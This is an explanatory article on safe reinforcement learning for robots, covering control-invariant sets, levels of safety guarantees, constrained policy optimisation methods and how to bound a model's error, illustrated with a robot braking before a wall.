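# Safe reinforcement learning for robots with provable guarantees

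## What it means to guarantee the safety of a robot that learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. On a physical robot, an error can break the machine or hurt someone, and safe reinforcement learning addresses that problem. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning policies that maximise the expected score in problems where the system must also perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints during learning, after it, or both. Some researchers seek a mathematical proof that the robot will stay within its limits, rather than relying on good test results alone. Much of the difficulty is in stating exactly what such a proof covers.

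### The learning loop and its hazards

A learning robot goes through the same loop many times a second. Its sensors measure the state, such as position and speed. The policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, outputs a motor command. The state then changes according to the robot's dynamics, which describe how it responds to its own actions and to outside forces. A reward function scores the step.

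Researchers formalise this loop as a Markov decision process. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, and not on how the robot got there. For a policy π, the quantity to maximise is the expected return

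J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at time step t and E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

The algorithm usually starts without the transition probabilities, so it has to collect experience, at first largely by trying actions at random. García and Fernández warn that this can lead to states that damage the robot or injure others. Random exploration also wears out equipment and requires costly resets. For such reasons, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls large-scale random exploration in the physical world generally impractical.

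Engineers can work around this in several ways. One is to build a robot that survives its own mistakes. The research platform in *The Open Ant* (2026) has large motors for its size and joint limits that prevent its parts from colliding. Making a more complex robot this sturdy would take much more effort, and sturdiness does not make a robot safer for bystanders. Another is to train in simulation, but a policy can then exploit errors in the simulator, as happened in early experiments with the same platform. A third is to add a recovery controller that takes over when the robot is about to fall. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), such a controller reduced how often a simulated four-legged robot fell during training. The controller can itself fail, though, and the method does not replace emergency stops, human supervision or formal validation.

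A robot can still be dangerous after training. Its reward function may favour dangerous behaviour, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast. Even with a sensible reward, a policy that does well on average can, in rare cases, end in disaster. García and Fernández reproduce an example, published by Heger in 1994, in which two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. In the worst case, the first earns only 44 + 2γ, while the second still earns 310 + 2γ. Maximising the expected return selects the first policy, which earns 1 more on average but 266 less in the worst case.

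### A robot, a wall and the point of no return

Suppose a robot drives straight toward a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v toward it. Its action is the commanded acceleration u, which ranges from −2 m/s² (full braking) to 2 m/s² (full acceleration toward the wall). The safety limit is d ≥ 0, so the robot may stop at the wall but not run into it. Versions of this example appear in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on safety filters by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), and in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a doctoral dissertation by Derajić (2026).

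Under full braking the robot needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop, which is 1 m at 2 m/s. Suppose that d = 0.8 m and v = 2 m/s. The robot has not touched anything and would pass a check based only on distance. But even if it brakes fully and immediately, it reaches the wall after about 0.55 seconds, at about 0.9 m/s. No policy can prevent this, however well trained. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that violate nothing now can lead to states where failure is unavoidable.

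A useful definition of a safe state therefore has to include the future. A state with d ≥ 0 satisfies the limit now, but it is safe only if some sequence of admissible actions keeps d ≥ 0 forever. For a robot moving toward the wall, this requires d ≥ v²/4, so the highest safe speed at 0.8 m from the wall is about 1.79 m/s. For a robot that is standing still or backing away, d ≥ 0 is enough.

These states form a control-invariant set, meaning that from any state in the set, some admissible action keeps the robot inside it. This can be checked using the spare distance, h = d − v²/4. Under full braking, d and v²/4 both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant until the robot stops, and u = 0 then keeps it in place. When h is positive, the robot does not yet have to brake fully. When h = 0 and the robot is still moving forward, it must brake fully, because weaker braking would use up distance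 it needs for stopping. The state in the example has h = −0.2 m.

There are also smaller control-invariant sets. An engineer who assumes the brakes can deliver only 1 m/s² would require d ≥ v²/2. The robot can stay inside this set, but the set excludes d = 1.5 m at v = 2 m/s, a state from which the real robot could stop with half a metre to spare. A proof is called conservative when it rules out useful behaviour that is safe, as this one does. Hobbs and colleagues note that the sets engineers can write down for complex systems may be far smaller than the largest one possible. The largest set for the wall problem can be derived by hand, but realistic robots need the computational methods described in a later section.

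The calculation needed only the limit, the dynamics and the strength of the brakes, not the policy. This makes it possible to prove a safety guarantee for a robot whose policy is a large neural network that nobody can analyse, provided that something other than the policy applies the brakes in time.

### The form of every theorem

The guarantee for the wall is that the robot never runs into it, no matter how long it operates, if the robot moves as the equations describe, its brakes deliver 2 m/s², it starts with d ≥ v²/4, and full braking takes over whenever the spare distance falls to zero. Theorems in this field have the same parts: assumptions, a set of starting states, a limit, and a length of time for which the limit holds.

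Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state a general version. They suppose a function that checks a state and an action and returns 1 only if it can verify the action as safe. It may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. A state counts as provably safe if it has at least one verified action. Their proposition is that a robot that starts in a provably safe state always has a sequence of verified actions that keeps it safe until the end of the episode, that is, of one run of the task. The proof is by induction. To pass the check, an action must lead to a safe state that again has a verified action, so the argument that worked at one step works at the next. (The last state of a finite episode needs no further action.)

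Safety guarantees can differ greatly in what they require and what they assume. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) requires safety at every time step, with no time limit, for every starting state in a given set. To guarantee this, it assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic.

If an assumption fails, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the robot. Suppose worn brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. A robot at d = 1 m and v = 2 m/s, which is safe under the theorem, then hits the wall at 1 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a conformant model, one whose predictions include everything the real system might do. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure used to formulate the problem. Readers of a safety proof should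 therefore probably spend more time on its assumptions than on its conclusion.

### How strong the guarantee is, and when it begins

Brunke and colleagues sort guarantees into three levels. They write each limit as a function c of the state, the action and the random disturbance, and the robot respects the limit when c ≤ 0.

- At Level I the method only encourages the robot to respect the limit. It may add a penalty to the objective, or it may bound the expected total of c over an episode, which is an expected-cost constraint, the subject of the next section.
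- At Level II, c ≤ 0 holds with at least a stated probability p.
- At Level III, c ≤ 0 holds at every time step in every case that the assumptions cover. This is the hard guarantee, and it corresponds to p = 1.

For the wall, a Level I bound might allow an average of 0.01 collisions per episode, so a training run of 10,000 episodes could include about 100 collisions without breaking the bound. At Level II, a probability per time step is a much weaker guarantee than the same probability for a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

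A second kind of probability comes from the training data. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) let the designer require that the robot stay in a safe set for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm estimates from a finite number of trial runs whether a policy meets this requirement, and those estimates can be wrong. They prove that if the first policy meets the requirement, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, every policy over K updates stays within a margin of it, where δ̄ is the chance of a bad estimate that the designer accepts at each update. With 1,000 updates and δ̄ = 0.00001, that probability is at least 99%. The margin shrinks as the number of trial runs grows, but any systematic bias in the estimates remains. "With high probability" therefore refers here to randomness in the training process,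 which is separate from each policy's probability of collision.

The other distinction, drawn by Zhao and colleagues, is between methods that make only the final policy safe and methods that make every policy produced during training safe. Safety after convergence is easier to pursue because the method needs fewer assumptions and the algorithm can visit unsafe states and learn from them, which tends to improve the reward. However, it usually comes without a proof. Safety only after convergence seems acceptable when early mistakes are harmless, as in a simulator, but it is not much help for a robot that learns on a factory floor. *State-wise Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, a research programme page from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that guarantees should hold at every time step because a single failure may be irreversible. Safety throughout training requires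 prior knowledge, since the engineer must be able to identify safe actions before the robot has learned anything.

### Three families of methods

A hierarchical method places a safety filter between a learned policy and the robot's motors. The filter passes safe actions and changes the others. Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a filter does not become harder to verify as the controller whose actions it checks becomes more complex. They give an example in which a human pilot takes the place of the learned policy. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turning F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

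A projection method moves an unsafe action to the nearest action certified as safe. Suppose the robot is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, and the policy outputs u = 1. After one step, it would be 0.995 m from the wall but need 1.10 m to stop. The nearest safe action is u = 0, which leaves the robot exactly 1 m from the wall, the distance it needs to stop. Projection lets the robot coast for one more step, whereas a simpler filter would brake fully. Zhao and colleagues observe that projecting back into a certified set requires a lot of prior knowledge about the environment.

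A progressive method starts from a known safe policy or region and enlarges it as data justify. An engineer who trusts the brakes to slow the robot at 1 m/s² begins by keeping it at least 2 m from the wall when it is moving at 2 m/s. If measured stops then support 1.6 m/s², the distance can shrink to 1.25 m. This method needs less prior knowledge than projection, but Zhao and colleagues describe its exploration as more conservative, because the region grows only once enough information confirms that the larger one is safe.

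These families overlap. "Hierarchical" describes a system's architecture and "projection" describes how it corrects actions, so one system can be both. For example, the system of Yun and colleagues keeps a learned backup policy in reserve to steer the robot into a small region where a simple controller can keep it. A projection layer then changes each action of the main policy to the nearest one that still lets the backup policy reach that region. A hierarchical system that replaces every unsafe action with full braking does not use projection.

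### Where the programme came from

Work on guaranteeing the safety of a robot that learns draws on two research traditions, the older of which is control theory. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo published conditions under which the solution of a differential equation stays inside a given set. Menner and Lavretsky translated the German original into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024), and they credit it as the foundation of set invariance. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) traces the development from Nagumo's work through barrier certificates to control barrier functions, which turn a limit on states into a limit on the current action.

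The other tradition began with decisions under risk. Howard and Matheson studied risk-sensitive objectives in 1972, Heger proposed maximising the worst-case return in 1994, and Geibel and Wysotzki included the probability of reaching an error state in the objective in 2005. Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 and found it extremely pessimistic. In 2015, García and Fernández divided the literature into methods that change what the algorithm optimises and methods that change how it explores. This division describes where safety enters the algorithm, but not how strong the resulting guarantee is.

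Later surveys were organised around the strength of the guarantee. Brunke and colleagues proposed the three levels to give control and learning researchers a common vocabulary. They reported that the safe-learning literature had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years. At the Technical University of Munich, Krasowski and colleagues used the name "provably safe reinforcement learning" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation, and excluded work that only verifies a finished policy. Zhao and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon, wrote the first review of "state-wise" safe reinforcement learning, in which the limit must hold at every time step of every run.

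Hard guarantees remain difficult to scale. Yun and colleagues tested their method on control tasks with up to 10 state variables, and they say earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical at that size. Mestres and colleagues ran learned policies on a humanoid robot, which is far more complicated, but their guarantee is probabilistic. They acknowledge that the version they ran on hardware does not meet all of the guarantee's assumptions.

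## Writing the safety requirement, and what constrained reinforcement learning promises

A learning algorithm can account for a safety limit only if the problem statement includes it. For the robot and the wall, the simplest way to include it is a cost function C that equals 1 at any time step when the robot hits the wall and 0 otherwise. If a collision ends the episode, each episode's total cost is either 0 or 1, and the average over many episodes approaches the probability of a collision.

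An engineer could also define C as the robot's shortfall in stopping distance, max(0, v²/4 − d), which is 0.2 m when the robot is 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s. This cost rises before the robot hits the wall, whereas the collision cost stays at zero until impact. But the engineer must already know how strong the brakes are to write this formula.

### Budgets and step-by-step limits

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions, each of which has a budget b. With a single cost, the problem is to

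maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ b,

where J(π) is the expected return, as before, and J_C(π) is the expected cost. Altman's 1999 book on these processes is the standard reference. When the problem is finite and its model is known, linear programming can find the best policy, but Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that high-dimensional control needs other methods.

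Discounting makes sense for rewards but can distort a safety limit. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start. If every collision happened at step 100, a budget of 0.01 would allow about 27 collisions per thousand episodes.

Without discounting, the same budget allows ten crashes, and the constraint doesn't limit where they happen. If one episode in a hundred starts in a difficult position, the constraint allows a policy to crash in all of those episodes and no others. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) observed this kind of behaviour on a simulated double pendulum. Two standard algorithms learned to favour the task from some starting states and safety from others, so the average cost was acceptable but individual runs varied widely.

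A state-wise constraint removes this freedom. Zhao and colleagues write it as C ≤ w, where w is the highest cost allowed in any single step. For the collision cost, w = 0 means the robot never hits the wall.

Setting the expected-cost budget to zero also requires collisions to have probability zero, because costs are never negative. But a learning algorithm estimates the average cost from samples. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 episodes will show no crash in about 99% of batches of 100 episodes, and those batches give the algorithm no evidence that the policy violates the budget.

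### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to handle a budget is to charge the policy for its costs and keep adjusting the price. The price is a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and the combined objective is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b).

The algorithm searches for the policy that makes L largest and the multiplier that makes it smallest. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The robot runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, from which the algorithm estimates the return and the cost.
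2. An ordinary reinforcement learning update improves the policy, with r − λC in place of the reward r.
3. The multiplier becomes max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − b)), where α is a step size. It rises while the policy is over budget and falls while the policy is under budget.

The cost tends to oscillate because the multiplier responds to past violations. Suppose the robot can approach the wall quickly or slowly. The fast approach earns 2 more points but ends in a collision in 5% of episodes, while the slow approach never does. The fast approach scores better when 0.05λ < 2, or λ < 40. Suppose also that the budget is 0.01, α is 100, λ starts at 0, and each policy update picks the higher-scoring approach, or the slow one in a tie.

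For the first ten iterations the robot drives fast, and λ climbs by 4 each time. When λ reaches 40, the policy switches to the slow approach, and λ starts to fall by 1 per iteration. Training soon settles into a cycle of one fast iteration followed by four slow ones. The collision rate averaged over the cycle is exactly 1%, as required, but one policy in five crashes in 5% of its episodes, five times the budget. The best policy for this budget would choose the fast approach at random in a fifth of episodes, but the algorithm never produces it.

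A neural network changes more gradually than this, which makes the jumps smaller but adds a delay between a higher multiplier and safer behaviour. Achiam and colleagues saw this delay in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the return.

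Using a fixed penalty coefficient is no easier. In the same four-legged task, a coefficient of 1 produced policies with very high costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. Later work replaced the simple multiplier update with a PID controller, the standard feedback rule in industrial control. Sootla and colleagues found that this made training somewhat more stable but left the final policies about as safe as before.

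The theory of the Lagrangian method guarantees only that the policy's expected cost is within the budget at convergence. Before then, policies may exceed the budget by any amount.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy near the budget throughout training. It is a trust-region method, which limits how far one update may move the policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, averaged over the states the old policy visits. This distance may not exceed a step size δ.

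Before an update, the algorithm needs to know what the new policy will cost, and it has data only from the old one. It uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s minus the expected future cost of following the old policy from s. The predicted cost of a new policy π is

J_C(old policy) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

with states from the old policy's runs and actions from the new policy. The prediction is accurate for small updates. It becomes less so as the new policy starts to reach states that the old one seldom visited.

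Even this problem is hard to solve directly for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO replaces the return and the predicted cost with straight-line approximations. Suppose the policy's only parameter is its approach speed. At 1.5 m/s it crashes in 0.8% of episodes, and this rate is rising by 2 percentage points per m/s. The linearised constraint allows speeds up to 1.6 m/s, where the line reaches the budget of 1%. If the true curve bends upward, the actual rate at 1.6 m/s might be 1.3%. A smaller trust region reduces such errors.

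When a policy exceeds the cost limit by so much that no step inside the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint, CPO ignores the reward for that iteration and takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. A line search then shortens the step, whether normal or recovery, until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. CPO also computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, which avoids the overshoot caused by the Lagrangian method's accumulated multiplier.

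Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how badly one update can go wrong:

J_C(new policy) ≤ b + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these values. Reducing the second term to 0.01 with the same γ and ε would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and each update would then barely change the policy.

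The bound still helps explain what drives the error. The excess grows with the square root of the step size and, for discount factors near 1, roughly with the square of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). But an engineer cannot use the bound to predict how often a particular robot will crash. It also assumes exact averages and an exact solution to the update problem, whereas the program uses samples, learned estimates and linear approximations. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a constraint that also accounts for the spread of costs. Its bounds also loosen as the discount factor approaches 1 and leave out estimation error.

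In practice CPO performs much better than its theorem guarantees. Achiam and colleagues tested it in simulation on a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid with 102 state variables, with 5 or 10 random seeds per task. The robots had to run in a circle wider than the permitted area or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all of the tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the simplest ones. This is expected, since a policy that stays well below the limit usually gives up reward. An engineer who sets a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode should therefore expect about that many.

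### Limiting the worst step

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapt CPO to limits that apply at each step. Constraining every step separately would take too much computation, so their algorithm, SCPO, constrains the highest cost of the episode. It adds the running maximum of the cost to the state and records each increase. If the robot is short of stopping distance by 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 m in five successive steps, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, and their sum is the maximum, 0.5 m. Because the maximum is now a sum, SCPO can reuse the mathematics of expected totals.

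Under the theorem, the expected maximum cost is at most w after each exact update. Unlike CPO, SCPO includes the error term in the constraint it solves, so the bound has no extra term beyond w. The guarantee is still about an average. If one run in a hundred ends up 1 m short of stopping distance and the others never fall short, the expected maximum is 0.01 m. Limiting the maximum cost instead of the total makes no difference for a collision that ends the episode, because a cost that can occur only once has the same maximum and total. SCPO helps more with violations that can recur within an episode, where a cumulative budget does not distinguish many small violations from a single large one.

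Zhao, Chen and colleagues also compared the theoretical upper bound with the actual expected maximum during training on one simulated task. The actual values lay between 0.01 and 0.05, and the bound was only about 0.001 higher, far tighter than in the CPO example above. Early in training, however, approximation errors made the two overlap, so the computed bound was not reliably above the true value.

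The "absolute" version tries to control single runs as well as the average. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, require

mean + k × variance ≤ w,

where the mean and variance are those of the maximum cost in an episode, and k is a number that the engineer chooses. By Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity can lie far above its mean, the maximum then stays within w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1). The symbol ψ stands for the smallest variance that any policy has. With ψ = 0.01 and k = 100, the probability is at least 99%.

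This formula requires ψ to be positive, which is awkward for a safety problem. A policy that always stops before the wall has a maximum cost of zero in every run, so that cost has no variance. With ψ = 0, the guaranteed probability is also zero, even though the policy is perfectly safe.

The implemented algorithm also differs from the one the theorem covers. Zhao, Li and colleagues turn two theoretical quantities into tuning parameters and replace some maxima over states with averages, because this made training better and more stable. These seem to be reasonable engineering choices, but the probability stated in the theorem no longer applies to the program that produces the policy.

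### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla and colleagues take a different approach, called Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"). Suppose the robot may spend at most 3 seconds per episode within half a metre of the wall. An ordinary policy takes only position and speed as input, so it acts the same way whether the robot has used none of this time or nearly all of it. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget z to the state. In their experiments, z starts at the full budget and falls by the cost of each step. If z drops below zero, the reward function imposes a penalty from then on. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified problem.

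With an infinite penalty, if an optimal policy exists and its expected penalty is finite, it stays within the budget with probability 1, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected penalty infinite. Sootla and colleagues also prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the optimal values for finite penalties converge to those for the infinite penalty as the finite penalty grows.

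A computer needs a finite penalty, so a policy can score higher despite rare violations. If the penalty for a violation is 200 points, a shortcut that earns 2 extra points and breaks the budget in 0.5% of episodes still raises the average score. A larger penalty makes this less likely but can destabilise training. In the double-pendulum tests, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 per step reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons. The theorem also applies to an optimal policy, which training a neural network is not guaranteed to find.

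Sootla and colleagues trained with 5 random seeds and tested each policy on 100 trajectories. In a pendulum task, three algorithms with the added budget variable never went over budget in these tests, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions sometimes did. The researchers describe the policies as safe with probability 1, but a true violation rate as high as about 0.6% could also produce 500 trajectories within budget. In Safety Gym, a more complex set of simulated navigation tasks, a few trajectories went over budget.

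The extra variable adds little when the requirement is to avoid hitting the wall. The first collision ends the episode, so the remaining budget never changes while the robot can still respond, and the method reduces to a large penalty for crashing. Sauté RL also does not address violations during training, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge.

### Zero violation in small problems

For problems with finitely many states and actions, some theorems cover every episode of training. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves one for an algorithm named OptPess-LP. The algorithm starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it has one policy known to be safe, whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below the budget b.

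The algorithm counts how often the robot has tried each action in each state and estimates the costs and transitions from these counts. It then adds a bonus to every estimated reward and a margin to every estimated cost, with a larger margin for actions the robot has rarely tried. It picks the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost fits within the budget. The bonus encourages the robot to explore, and the margin stops it from exploring where the cost might be too high.

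At the start, only the known policy qualifies. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives the basic reason: without further assumptions, nobody can tell that an action in an unknown problem is unsafe until they have tried it at least once. The known policy also needs slack, meaning a gap between c⁰ and b. Uncertainty raises any policy's inflated cost above its estimated cost, so if the safe policy already used the whole budget, the algorithm could not certify anything.

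Slack also affects how fast the robot learns, which is usually measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy. Liu and colleagues bound the regret over K episodes by a quantity that grows with √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks. The bound is also inversely proportional to the slack, b − c⁰. With a budget of 0.01, a starting policy that crashes in 0.9% of episodes has an eighth of the slack of one that crashes in 0.2%, so its regret bound is eight times as large. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the dependence on episode length from H³ to H^2.5, where H is the number of steps, but the bound still depends on slack.

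These "zero violation" theorems show that, with high probability, the policy's *expected* cost is within the budget in every episode. The name is misleading, because a robot with a budget of 0.01 can still crash in about 1% of its training episodes. But the result is stronger than many others in this area. Yu and colleagues explain that a common measure adds up violations over all episodes, with episodes under budget cancelling those over budget. By that measure, the cycle in the Lagrangian example has no violation.

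The method is also far too slow for a robot. Suppose an engineer divides the wall problem into 100 distances and 40 speeds, which gives 4,000 states, and uses episodes of 100 steps. In OptPess-LP, the margin on each estimated cost is 1 + 100 × 4,000 = 400,001 times an uncertainty term that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. With a budget of 0.01 and a starting policy with a cost of 0.002, the robot would have to repeat the starting policy for more than 10²⁰ episodes before the algorithm allowed it to try another. A tighter analysis would lower this number, but the margin grows with the number of states, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many.

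Liu and colleagues also cover the case in which a safe policy exists but is not known in advance. The robot may then exceed the budget during training, but their theorem shows that the total excess stays below a constant, however long training lasts.

### Evidence from benchmarks and robots

Safety Gym appeared in 2019 and became a common benchmark for constrained methods. Zhao, Chen and colleagues added more robots and obstacles to it. They then compared SCPO with eight other algorithms on 14 test suites, whose simulated robots included drones, walkers and a humanoid. The robot had to reach a goal without entering marked hazards or hitting pillars, and the cost limit for every safe algorithm was zero.

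SCPO brought the cost close to zero after convergence in most of the reported tasks. CPO and the Lagrangian method did not, even though they had the same cost limit. Two methods that correct actions with a learned safety layer also failed to do so, in at least one case because a linear model of the cost was inaccurate for such nonlinear robots. On the humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per time step, but several other methods had a lower cost per episode because SCPO took longer routes around the hazards. The ranking of two algorithms can therefore depend on whether the requirement limits the cost per step or per episode.

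These results support SCPO over older constrained methods, but violations were at best "close to zero", and only after training had converged. The hazards are also areas that a simulated robot can drive through, so the only consequence of a violation is lost points.

Recent work has applied constrained learning to physical robots, mostly by training in simulation first. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trains a walking policy for Bolt, a two-legged robot with point-shaped feet, and transfers it directly to the hardware. The constraint limits the probability of a violation over the states and actions the policy encounters, which is roughly the share of time steps with a violation rather than the share of runs with one.

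In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested a six-legged robot outdoors on stairs and snow-covered slopes. Their system combines learning with a model-based controller that enforces hard and soft constraints, so it relies on more than a cost budget. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) limits how abruptly a humanoid may move at each step, with separate limits for the upper and lower body. The resulting policies worked on a Unitree G1 across varied terrain. Settings that suit four-legged robots often make a humanoid too cautious or prevent training from converging, and the paper describes constrained learning on humanoid hardware as an open challenge.

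Learning on the robot itself is harder because violations happen on physical hardware. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the weights in the reward function during training so that a physical four-legged robot can learn while respecting its constraints. It notes that no constrained method had yet guaranteed near-zero violations, especially during learning. It also describes a six-legged robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes without falling, using a reward for speed alone. That robot was stable because of its extra legs, so training without violations can be due more to the robot's design than to the algorithm.

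### Why engineers still choose these methods

Constrained reinforcement learning needs no equations of motion. An engineer supplies a simulator or a robot, a cost and a budget, and the algorithm learns a policy from data. It also works for large systems. CPO handled a humanoid with 102 state variables in 2017, while the provably safe method of Yun and colleagues handled up to 10 in 2026. SCPO adds little computation to CPO, taking about as much time and graphics memory on one task.

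A separate constraint is often easier to set than a penalty in the reward because a limit on torque or joint speed has physical units, unlike a penalty weight. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* cites earlier work on four-legged robots in which separating constraints from the reward simplified training and improved transfer from simulation to hardware. For requirements such as energy use, wear or smooth motion, a limit on the average may be what the engineer wants.

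Avoiding collisions with people requires a hard limit throughout training. As Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, enforcing such a limit requires prior knowledge of the dynamics. The engineer has to supply that knowledge as a model and a bound on its error.

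## Modelling the robot and bounding the model's error

Engineers can measure how far a robot travels when it brakes hard from 2 m/s, or they can predict the distance from its dynamics. Expected-cost methods rely on trials of this kind, while a stronger guarantee during training needs the prediction. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no conformant model exists. Engineers can test a finished controller without a model, but they have to run it on the robot, which can crash during the test.

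### What the engineer knows

Knowledge of the dynamics comes in roughly three grades: equations, a simulator, and a model learned from data.

Equations are the most useful kind of model because algebra covers every state at once. The rule d ≥ v²/4 came from one line of mechanics and holds at every speed. But equations contain numbers, such as braking strength, that can be wrong or go out of date.

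Some engineers have only a simulator that returns the next state for any state and action, and they can't see its code. Each query gives the result for only one state and action. A simulated stop from 2 m/s proves nothing about a stop from 2.1 m/s unless we also assume a limit on how much the outcome can change between the two speeds. The result also applies only to the simulator, whose brakes may be better than the robot's.

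A learned model, often a neural network fitted to recorded motion, can capture friction or air flow that nobody has written equations for. However, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that fitting makes the average error small, while a safety proof needs a limit on the largest error.

### The disturbance bound

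In all three cases the engineer can write the real motion as the model's prediction plus an error:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ w̄.

Here x is the state, u the action and f the model. The disturbance w represents everything the model leaves out, including worn parts, payloads and wind, and w̄ is the disturbance bound. A robust proof must hold for every sequence of disturbances within the bound.

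For the robot and the wall, the model predicts that full braking reduces speed by 0.2 m/s in each 0.1-second step. If worn brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the real drop is 0.16 m/s, so w is 0.04 m/s. Stopping from 2 m/s then takes 1.25 m instead of 1 m, so a proof that assumed 1 m no longer holds.

An engineer who had set w̄ = 0.04 m/s would have planned for 1.25 m from the start. Setting w̄ = 0.1 m/s would also be safe, but the robot would have to begin braking 2 m from the wall. It is therefore useful to find a bound for each part of the state that is just large enough. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), which presents a method for screening control problems before training, does this with one-step residuals, the differences between measured and predicted next states. For a quadrotor, the ground effect, the extra lift close to the ground, appeared almost entirely as an error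 in vertical velocity.

### Conformance checking

Conformance checking derives the bound on the model's error, called the error set, from recorded runs. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines the test for physical robots. Engineers run the robot through different motions and record the commands and measurements. For each moment of a motion, they compute the model's reachable set, which contains every output that the model and its error set allow at that moment. The model is reachset conformant if every measurement lies inside the reachable set for the moment it was taken. If any measurement lies outside, the engineers must enlarge the error set. The goal is the smallest error set whose reachable sets contain all the measurements.

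Lützow and colleagues find the error set with a single optimisation. They give each source of error, such as motor torque or sensor noise, a fixed shape and an unknown scaling factor. They express the requirement that the reachable sets contain the recordings as linear constraints, and use a linear program to find the scaling factors that make those sets smallest. For nonlinear robots, the method linearises the model around each planned motion and enlarges the error set to make up for the linearisation. In a test on a simulated quadrotor, this made the sets 7% to 30% larger.

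Contact is harder to model because a robot's motion changes abruptly when it touches something. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) handle this by adding uncertainty to the motion and to the switch between free motion and contact. They tested the approach on two robots with three degrees of freedom.

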